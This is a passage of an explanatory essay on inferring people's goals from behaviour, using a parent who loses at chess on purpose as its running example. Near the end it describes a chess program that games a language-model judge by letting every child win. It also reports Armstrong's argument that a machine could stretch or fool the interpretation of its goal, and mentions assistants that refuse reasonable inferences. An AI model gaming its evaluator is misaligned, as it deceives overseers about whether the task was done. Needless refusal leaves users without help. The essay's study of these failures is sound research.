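Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with help. When the agent was optimal, the neural network trained on known goals earned 86.9 per cent of the maximum, while an exact planning method earned 98.1 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the planners available in 2019.

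When the agent was optimal, the network without help predicted 72 per cent of its actions in new mazes, more than any other method, but it had learned almost nothing useful about the agent's goals. The exact method predicted only 26 per cent, the lowest share, even though it had learned nearly everything about those goals. This is partly because several actions are often equally good, and knowing the goal isn't enough to predict which one the agent will pick.

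The assumption about known goals resembles how people judge the parent. We can work through an example by hand if we replace the network with a Boltzmann planner. Suppose somebody tells the learner that the parent wants to win prize matches. The parent plays the strong move 90 per cent of the time in those matches, which gives β ≈ 7.3. The learner then watches games at home, where the parent plays the weak move 80 per cent of the time. With the same planner, a win at home must be worth about −0.63 times as much as a win in a match, so the learner correctly infers that the parent wants to lose at home.

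This depends on the label. If the parent's play at home had been labelled as an attempt to win, the learner would have learned a β of −4.6 and then interpreted the parent's strong play in matches as an attempt to lose. Shah and colleagues warn of this kind of reversal.

It also depends on the parent planning the same way in both places. If the parent is cooking dinner during the game at home, the learner will mistake the parent's distraction for a wish to lose. Shah and colleagues call their assumption strong because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

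### What a wrong human model costs

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how easily small errors in the model lead to large errors about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any human model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose goals are so far from those the learner infers that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues constructed such a person by changing the model's predictions only at the actions the learner happened to observe. In their illustration, a person with one unusual set of tastes is a billion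 times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny range around the observed one.

Real people are unlikely to deviate in so inconvenient a way. The encouraging result excludes such cases and gives a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The *divergence* measures how far the person's real choices depart from the model's predictions, given the person's true goals, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c measures how sharply the probability of a choice depends on the person's goals. If the limit holds, halving the error in the human model halves the largest error we should expect in the reward.

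It holds only if behaviour changes smoothly with goals. Roughly, once an action starts to become less attractive as a value grows stronger, it must not become more attractive again as that value increases further. Most simple biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found an easy navigation problem where it fails.

Strong play may not become steadily rarer as parents take more interest in their child's chess. A parent with no interest may play their strongest moves out of habit, one with some interest may lose on purpose, and one who cares a great deal may play hard because hard games teach more. A preference-learning method that assumed a steady decline would rate the most devoted parent as the least interested.

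Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. With simulated players who were impatient, had practised too little or held false beliefs about physics, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the learner's model resembled these people rather than a near-perfect pilot, the better it estimated where they wanted to land.

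A deliberate loss, however, is a large departure from the model. If the learner expects a player who wants to win to make the weak move 20 per cent of the time, an honest player who makes it 29 per cent of the time produces a divergence of about 0.02. The parent, who makes it 80 per cent of the time, produces a divergence of about 0.83, which is about 36 times as large.

If only one in 50 of the parent's games is against the daughter, and the model is right about the rest, the average falls to about 0.02 again. The limit then looks as reassuring as it does for the honest player. But all of the error is in the games against the daughter, so a learner could have a small average error and still misunderstand the parent in every one of them.

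### Showing and doing

A chess coach may want to win and still prefer a weaker move because of what it will teach the pupil. Researchers call this a *pedagogic action*, one chosen partly to teach the person watching.

In 2016, Mark Ho and colleagues ran an experiment on the difference between showing and doing. Sixty people crossed coloured grids to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points when stepped on. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that a second person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and they also received that person's points as a bonus. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles. An observer who thought they were only trying to reach the goal would find the loops pointless.

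Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reanalysed these data with a model from Ho's group. It gives a teacher the reward

r′ = r + κ × (rise in the watcher's belief in the true reward)

where r is the ordinary reward and κ, which is zero or more, measures how much the person cares about teaching.

A similar formula applies to the coach. Suppose the strong move wins 90 per cent of games and teaches the pupil a trick 5 per cent of the time, while the weak move wins 60 per cent and teaches it 40 per cent of the time. The weak move lowers the chance of winning by 0.3 and raises the chance of teaching the trick by 0.35, so the coach should play it if κ is above about 0.86. This coach still prefers winning to losing, but a learner without the teaching term would infer from the weak moves that the coach wants to lose.

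Armstrong fits the original formula less well. In the experiment, teachers tried to reveal what was rewarding, and a watcher who understood this could benefit from it. Armstrong wanted his daughter to see the chess trick but not to see that he was letting her win. Representing how he misled her about his goal would require a negative κ, which the model excludes, much as the others exclude negative values of β.

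#### The case for expecting a teacher

A learner can draw stronger conclusions when both sides know that one of them is teaching. Fisac and colleagues simulated a person and a robot cooking together, where only the person knew the recipe. In one scene, the robot expects the person to want salad, but she wants soup, so she waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so a robot that expects her to choose informative actions can infer that she wants soup.

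With four possible recipes and β = 5, such a pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time. When the person ignored what the robot might infer, and the robot assumed as much, the pair succeeded 46 per cent of the time. With a much less reliable person (β = 1), the success rates were 29 and 24 per cent. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so the experiment did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

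#### Which misreading costs more

Milli and Dragan call a person *literal* if they simply pursue the goal. A literal robot assumes that people do this, while a pedagogic robot assumes that people are teaching it.

Suppose a robot watches someone to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is allowed, and it starts with a probability of one half that the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

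The literal robot's conclusion is in the right direction but too weak if the person was teaching, whereas the pedagogic robot's conclusion is certain but false if the person was literal and the grass was allowed.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any task where person and robot share the same payoff. A robot that takes a teacher literally always does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. They first showed that a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because teaching improves on literal behaviour when the robot is literal. They then showed that a literal robot does at least as well with a literal person as a pedagogic robot would, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

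The data from the 60 participants agreed. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the safe colours slightly more often than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

People's inconsistency explains part of this. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who played for themselves, but the pedagogic model better described only 70 per cent of the people who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead after that fall, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

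Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of teachers did not help, which seems odd until one separates predicting actions from inferring goals. Milli and Dragan prove with nine invented observations that a model can be better at the first and worse at the second. The observations can stand for nine chess players:

- Three want to lose. Two of them give away a piece, and one makes a quiet weak move.
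- Six want to win. Two of them make a quiet weak move, and four make a strong one.

Model A matches these proportions. Model B is the same except that players who want to win make the quiet weak move two times in three, instead of the true rate of one in three. The nine moves are four times as probable under model A as under model B.

But suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for the two goals. After a quiet weak move, model A leaves them equal, while model B makes wanting to win twice as likely as wanting to lose. Two of the three players who made that move did want to win, so model B does better. Its error about how players behave offsets the learner's error about how many of them want to win, so correcting only one of the two errors makes the inference worse.

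The riskier misreading for a household assistant watching Armstrong play would be to think he was teaching the assistant, when he was teaching his daughter. The assistant would then look for a message in each move, and might conclude that he was showing it how he wanted chess played. If it instead took his moves literally, his next game against an adult could correct it.

### The child's side of the board

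The daughter also has preferences that a machine might learn, but she plays badly for a different reason, as she is still finding out what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can infer from someone in her position. Stuart Russell, whose objection about Kasparov began the dispute, is one of the four researchers. Most earlier methods assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed during the observation.

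They consider two ways a person might learn. A *no-regret* learner may choose badly at first, but the average reward lost by not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. Suppose the daughter is trying out openings to find the one she enjoys most, and each game gives her an enjoyment between 0 and 1. An observer can simply guess that the opening she played last is her favourite. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than hers. If she has lost at most 10 after 100 games, the observer has lost at most 11.

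The observer cannot learn much else about her tastes. If she has played the same opening in every game, she may enjoy it far more than the others or enjoy them all equally, and she would have no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. An observer who knew only her favourite opening could not advise her on what to play if an opponent prevented it.

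The other kind of learner follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that improve over time. A daughter who learns this way keeps playing the openings she likes less, but the less she likes one, the less often she plays it. An observer can count her choices and infer how much she enjoys each opening, and the average error shrinks as she plays more games. Her lapses are therefore informative if they follow the formula. The calculation also divides by β, so the observer has to know how reliably she chooses the openings she prefers before inferring how much she enjoys each one.

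Under the no-regret assumption, an observer who was sure that people learn would have to reject both winning and losing as the parent's goal. If the parent wanted to win, playing the weak move 80 per cent of the time would give up an average of 0.24 of a win per move, equivalent to 24 wins over 100 moves, with no sign of improvement. If the parent wanted to lose, playing the strong move the other 20 per cent of the time would give up 0.06 per move for as long as the pattern lasted. But the parent may want to lose and play the strong moves only to keep the daughter from noticing.

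The results about the daughter assume that the world she is learning about stays the same. But her father is part of that world, and he may concede less as she improves. If he always adjusts his play so that she wins about half the games, she will win about as often after a year of progress as she did at the start.

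## Language models as a source of the missing assumptions

Each method of learning preferences needs someone to supply assumptions about what people might want and how they choose. Armstrong suggests that programmers may not have to write these assumptions, because people have already put them into books, letters and web pages. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large amount of such text to continue it or answer questions about it. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that such a model can help distinguish Kasparov's weak moves from a parent's.

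### From shared assumptions to stated goals

The proposal has four steps:

1. People largely share the assumptions they use to tell goals from mistakes.
2. Their writing records these assumptions. A chess column does so openly when it calls a move a blunder, and a story does so by implication when it leaves the reader to work out why a father let his daughter win.
3. A model that learns to predict this text absorbs the assumptions along with everything else.
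4. A user can draw them out by describing what somebody did and asking what that person wanted.

If all four hold, a model can get from a description of behaviour to a description of a goal.

The alternative is to write the assumptions by hand, but Gorman and Armstrong (2022) consider them far too complex for that in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. Some assumptions are everyday psychology, such as which signs show that somebody is angry. Others concern conflicts between one person's preferences, for instance that moral values matter more than tastes. Others concern how preferences should extend to unexpected situations. People are often unaware that they hold such assumptions, so a programmer would struggle to list them all.

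The proposal doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the assumptions come from text that other people wrote and not from the player's behaviour.

But writing is also behaviour, and the theorem covers all behaviour. Even if a model could predict every sentence that anyone has written about parents and chess, a sceptic could still claim that all the writers had described people's goals wrongly. Developers who rely on the model's answers therefore have to assume that people's descriptions of goals and mistakes are roughly right. This is also a normative assumption, and no amount of text can prove it. But it can replace thousands of smaller assumptions, and few people would dispute it in ordinary cases.

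### Two questions for GPT-3

Armstrong tried the idea on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and has since replaced. He wrote two short descriptions, one in which Kasparov played Deep Blue for $700,000 and one in which he played his young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess". In both, Kasparov moved his queen to d3, and Armstrong wrote that this was suboptimal and that d4 would have been better. Armstrong then asked GPT-3 for its best guess about whether Kasparov really wanted to win.

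GPT-3's answer for the prize match was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win, and it mentioned his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. For the game with his daughter, its answer was that his intentions were hard to know for certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning. Armstrong called both answers sensible and reported that GPT-3 also did reasonably well on a few other examples.

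Two answers are very little evidence. Tossing a coin to choose between "wants to win" and "doesn't mainly want to win" would get both right one time in four. The second description also contained part of the answer, because it included what Kasparov was trying to do for his daughter. GPT-3 only had to infer that encouraging a child might matter more than beating her.

The answers also don't show that GPT-3 took the move into account. It could have given the same replies if Kasparov had played brilliantly. The test does show that a program could produce an ordinary human interpretation of both games without anyone writing a theory of chess or parenthood for it, and Armstrong claimed little more than that. He argued that GPT-3 had some judgement and that later models' would be better.

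A reader who repeated the test got the same results from text-davinci-003, but the original version, davinci, gave a wide range of creative and unhelpful replies. The reader attributed the difference to training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers help shape its later ones. Training on text alone did not make the assumptions easy to use, though davinci may have contained them and simply continued the question as if it were the opening of a story.

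### A better test

A stronger test would use pairs of stories that differ in one fact, and would include facts that make the obvious cue misleading. Each story would show the player making a weak move without stating the player's aim.

| Situation | Added fact | Answer from the obvious cue | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A champion plays a final for a large prize | None | Wants to win | Wants to win |
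| A champion plays a final for a large prize | Gamblers have paid him twice the prize to lose | Wants to win | Wants to lose |
| A father plays his small daughter | None | Wants to lose | Wants to lose |
| A father plays his small daughter | He has promised her that he will play his best | Wants to lose | Wants to win |

A model that had learned only to associate prizes with winning and children with losing would get half of these stories right, but never both in a pair. The fairest score is therefore the share of pairs in which the model gets both stories right. A model using only those associations would score zero, and random guessing would average 25 per cent. The test should also include irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the chessboard, to catch a model that changes its answer whenever the story changes.

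A tester can find out whether the model uses the behaviour as well as the setting by changing the move. In the earlier calculation, the probability that a parent playing at home wanted to lose was 70 per cent before the move, and a weak move raised it to 93 per cent. With the same figures, a strong move would lower it from 70 to 51 per cent. If a model gives the same answer after both moves, its answer reflects only prior assumptions about parents.

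The stories should also be new, because Armstrong published his two descriptions along with GPT-3's answers, and later models may have been trained on that page.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which it is hard to track who believes what. On these stories, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both released in 2024, scored only slightly above chance. Further training on stories from ExploreToM raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. A similar program could search for stories about losing on purpose.

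### How models do on stories about motives

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. Most of the tasks came from psychology. Early models such as Llama 2 got about half the answers right, and the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80 per cent.

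One kind of story involves exaggeration or pretended weakness. In one example, a businessman, Mr Zhao, has recently lost a lot of money and is about to bid for a valuable piece of land. He invites his rivals to dinner and talks at length about his failures, until they feel sorry for him and think his bid is hopeless. The right answer is that he wants them to relax so he can gain an advantage. The models' average accuracy on the established kinds of task, including this one, clustered between 90 and 100 per cent.

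Mr Zhao acts weak because he wants to win, whereas a parent plays weakly in order to lose. A model that had learned to infer hidden ambition from any show of weakness would interpret Mr Zhao correctly but make a mistake about the parent. The story is also easier to interpret than a game of chess, because the reader knows about the coming auction and can choose the hidden motive from four options.

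Another story is closer to Armstrong's games. Xiaoli loves her father's braised pork, which takes a long time to cook, but when he offers to make it one evening, she says no. The right answer to why she refuses is that she doesn't want to trouble him. She acts against her own wish for his sake, much as a parent loses a game on purpose for a child.

The tasks on which models did worse are more relevant to deliberate losing. Tong and colleagues single out one about harmful intentions, which requires comparing what a person intended with what happened. In one version, a hospital worker adds a fluid to a patient's drip although the label warns of a fatal overdose. The fluid is harmless and the patient is fine. Armstrong's accidental wins have the same structure, since he meant to lose and won. Two human annotators agreed on 93 per cent of these questions, yet the models' performance dropped markedly.

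Models also struggled to judge what other people can see. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on stories about hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on a task about how knowledge depends on what a person has perceived, which children usually master early. On questions about how things look from another position, the typical model got about 20 per cent right, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. To recognise that a parent is leaving a trick open, an observer has to consider whether the child can see it, so this weakness could directly affect the chess cases.

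These scores measure agreement with human judges, which Armstrong's proposal requires. But GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the stories, using the researchers' examples and instructions. Although people checked the stories in several rounds, the kind of story a language model tends to write may still be easier for language models than events in real families.

### How models do when they watch actions

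Researchers have also given models plain records of what somebody did. Unlike a story, these records don't indicate which facts matter, and the results are more uneven.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, asked three models to watch 200-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and name each player's strategy from a list of 19. The table gives the share of rounds in which a model named both strategies correctly.

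| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two players with different mixtures of moves | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random play against a player who reacts to the opponent's last move | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

An observer can identify the strategies in the first two matches by counting moves, but in the last match has to notice which move follows which, because a player who reacts to random moves will also play rock, paper and scissors about equally often. A model that just counted weak moves would likewise miss a parent who errs only where the child can take advantage.

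This was a small demonstration with models that are no longer the newest. It tested only whether they could identify policies, and a model that recognised every policy would still have to work out what the players wanted.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested goal recognition directly. They gave models a formal description of a task, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by lorry, a list of possible goals, and some of the actions an agent had taken. A model counted as correct if the true goal was among those it rated most likely. For comparison, a conventional program counted how many of each goal's required steps had already happened.

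| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of the actions | Accuracy with all the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, had an early lead partly because it named more goals, about five at a time compared with one or two for the conventional program. But it also benefited from seeing more actions, whereas GPT-4o gained almost nothing from them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on its general expectations about which goals were likely and did not revise them as evidence accumulated.

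If GPT-4o treated chess in the same way, it would call a champion's weak move an error and a parent's weak move a kindness, and it would usually be right. It would fail when the moves should change an observer's mind, such as when a champion keeps missing chances that a novice would take. Armstrong's two prompts could not have revealed this fault, because a model could answer both from general expectations.

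The results may understate the ability of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests, because the instructions required each model to give its scores before its explanation. Gusmão and colleagues say that reasoning first might help. The test was otherwise easy. The agents were pursuing their goals successfully, and the true goal was always on the list, so no model had to consider whether an agent had blundered or was failing on purpose.

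### Predicting actions instead of naming goals

The first reader to comment on Armstrong's proposal doubted that models could learn to infer goals from behaviour. The reader argued that text of the form "this person did X, so their goal was Y" is rare and often wrong or incomplete, because goals are hard to put into words. Since behaviour is easier to describe, the reader suggested using a model to predict what somebody with a given goal would do, then inverting it to find the goals that would lead to the observed behaviour.

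Bayes' rule offers a practical way to do this. A user can ask the model how likely a certain weak move is from a parent who wants to win and from one who wants to lose. The user can then combine the two answers with an estimate of how many parents want to lose, which gives the probability that this parent wanted to lose without asking the model for it directly.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested this approach with GPT-4o. An imaginary person starts near an open Chinese restaurant and walks past an open Mexican one until a Japanese one comes into view. The Japanese restaurant is closed, so the person goes back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

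The researchers asked GPT-4o directly about 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, and it gave the right one a probability of 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent an even split would give. Asking the model to reason in steps within a single prompt raised this to 11.9 per cent. When the model predicted the person's actions under each hypothesis and a program applied Bayes' rule, the probability rose to 48.4 per cent. If the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, this method gave the same hypothesis only 0.3 per cent.

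Under two other methods, which had the model reason and reflect repeatedly, confidence that the person preferred Chinese food increased. These methods treated the final outcome as the goal. An observer would make the same mistake by inferring from Armstrong's win that he wanted to win.

The experiment used one short walk, and even the best method assigned slightly less than half the probability to the right answer. Still, it supports the reader's suggestion. The method also helps with a question that earlier models of human error left open, namely where the list of possible goals comes from. Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o write the 20 hypotheses. A model trained on stories about parents and children might include "wants to lose" without a programmer having to think of it. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar method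 to a robot that builds something with a person and has to work out which design the person has in mind.

Inversion doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions. When the model predicts that a parent who wants to lose will play badly, it relies on the assumption that people usually act in ways that serve their goals. The reader also listed practical problems, such as that a person's real preferences may be too complex to describe in words, and that several goals may lead to the same predicted behaviour. A parent who wants a confident child and one who wants a quiet bedtime would both play badly, so their play wouldn't show which goal they had.

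Armstrong's own idea was to ask the model what the person prefers, how somebody could check this, and what further information is needed. This would work well for the two parents, because a good answer to the last question would be what they do when losing would not upset the child.

### Whether the words fit the world

Armstrong cautioned that the symbol grounding problem arises again in his proposal. A language model works with descriptions, so a machine could write sensibly about "human flourishing" without meaning by "human" and "flourishing" what people mean.

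Gorman and Armstrong give an example of a program that has the words but misses the connection between them. Someone types into a search engine that their nose is still dripping after last night's fight. A system that tracks influenza through searches might count this as a sign of flu, though anyone who understood the sentence would attribute the dripping to the fight.

A reader replied that grounding should not be a problem for capable models. People write that dogs are mammals more often than that they are reptiles because dogs are mammals, so a model that learns the patterns of language also learns a lot about the world. The success of language models since GPT-3 supports this reply, and a current model would be unlikely to make the mistake about the nose.

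Armstrong answered that a machine may understand words correctly and still have a reason to stretch their meaning. A goal phrased in words is easier to achieve if the words can mean something else. The reader thought this would happen only if the machine pursuing the goal also controlled how the words were interpreted. Armstrong replied that a machine separate from the interpreter could still fool it.

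Suppose a chess program earns a reward whenever a language model reads a report of its game against a child and judges that the child was encouraged. The program might learn to play games that encourage children. But it might instead learn that children who have just won say they are happy, and let every child win in ten moves. The language model could understand what "encouraged" means and still approve, because the reports would contain all the usual signs. The problem arises because the program tries hard to obtain a favourable judgement, so making language models better at answering questions about stories doesn't solve it.

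#### New situations

People have also not settled what their concepts mean in every case. Armstrong wants a machine to extend these concepts as people would and to avoid dangerous errors in unusual cases. The reader expected this to work wherever a concept reflects a natural division in the world, but admitted that people mean different things by "flourishing".

Whether someone is losing on purpose can quickly become unclear. A parent playing chess with a child might let a program choose weaker moves so that the child wins half her games. The parent could be losing on purpose, setting a handicap, or no longer playing at all. If people disagree about this, their writing can't contain the answer, and a confident reply from a language model would hide the disagreement.

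#### Knowledge that can be misused

A model that can distinguish people's goals from their mistakes also has information about the mistakes they make. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommended one video a day to people who had both real preferences and weaknesses, such as one for cliff-hangers. When the system had information about both and chose videos only to keep people watching, they finished about 77 per cent of the videos but ended up worse off than if they had done something else. With a system that always picked the video they would like best, they finished about 46 per cent and ended up better off.

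The result follows from how the researchers built the simulation, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it. They conclude that it is safer for a machine to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and then deduce their values from behaviour. Language models don't fit neatly into either plan, since the text they learn from is full of both values and biases.

### What a description already contains

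Armstrong called the queen move suboptimal in both prompts, and so judged it by the standard of winning. Armstrong also included the prize or the daughter and left out details such as the weather, having already decided what mattered. A machine watching the game through a camera would have to make those decisions itself.

A developer could reduce the problem by describing the move more neutrally, for example by saying that it lowered Kasparov's chance of winning from 60 per cent to 45, which doesn't imply that he wanted to win. The surroundings are harder to describe neutrally, because a person or another program still has to recognise Monopoly money and decide to mention it.

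Models that can interpret images may be able to write such descriptions themselves. The difficulty then lies in producing the description, where an error is harder to notice. If a program reported only that an adult had lost to a child after several mistakes, a language model reading the report could not tell that the adult had been hiding a smile. Tong and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss of information in their own tests, some of which turned pictures and animations into text.

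### Whose assumptions

A language model learns assumptions from the people who wrote its training text. If most of them think letting a child win is kind, the model may misjudge a family that thinks it is a lie. A father in that family would try to win against his daughter as a mark of respect, and the model might mistake his real errors for deliberate ones.

Human feedback further narrows the range of assumptions a language model supplies. The reader who compared the two versions of GPT-3 pointed out that developers could have chosen other groups of people to give the feedback, or given them different instructions. A company that wants a friendly product may prefer generous explanations of people's behaviour, and a model trained to give them would be less likely to suggest that a losing player is fixing the match.

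Tong and colleagues found that most models did almost equally well in Chinese and English. This is weaker evidence of shared assumptions than it seems, because the English questions were translated from the Chinese ones and kept the same correct answers. A model could do well in both languages by applying one culture's view of the stories. Tong and colleagues say future tests should cover more languages and cultures.

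One reply is that a model was probably trained on descriptions of many ways of raising children, and can take a family's views into account if somebody describes them. That may well work, but somebody has to know which views the family holds, and the simplest way to find out is often to ask them.

### Asking the parent

A machine can ask a parent whether they are trying to win, but it must also interpret the answer. Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't say what they want. Sometimes people don't yet know what they want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) draws on research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences while being asked about them. The system it describes keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language, with a probability for each, and revises the list during the conversation. This is meant to keep the system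 from settling on an interpretation too early, which is a common fault in conversational systems.

An assistant could also be too cautious. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes errors in which a model refuses to infer a character's beliefs, saying that the story does not provide the information. By the standard of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that reply would always be correct about a player's goals. But an assistant that always gave it would have to ask about things that would be obvious to any guest in the house.

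Where the machine asks can matter as much as what it asks. Suppose again that 70 per cent of parents want to lose to a small child, and that every parent who wants to win says so. With the child at the table, 95 per cent of those who want to lose also say they are trying to win, because the truth would spoil the child's win. The answer "I'm trying to win" then lowers the probability that the parent wants to lose only from 70 to 69 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the parents who want to lose would say this in private, the same answer given in private lowers the probability to 19 per cent.

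To interpret the answer correctly, the machine has to know that a parent may tell this lie in front of this listener. A language model could supply that knowledge, since stories about kind lies are common. But asking in private would not help with everyone. A match-fixer has reason to lie to anyone who asks, and a parent carried away by an attack may sincerely report a plan to lose that they have already abandoned.

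Asking can also do harm. If an assistant asks a father in front of his daughter whether he is letting her win, she learns that he might be, whatever he replies. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between predicting what other people will do, which most tests measure, and choosing one's own actions based on those predictions. An assistant could predict that the father will lie to protect his daughter's confidence and still ask him in front of her. It would do better to ask before the game, when she is out of the room, and to keep quiet about his moves if it missed that chance.
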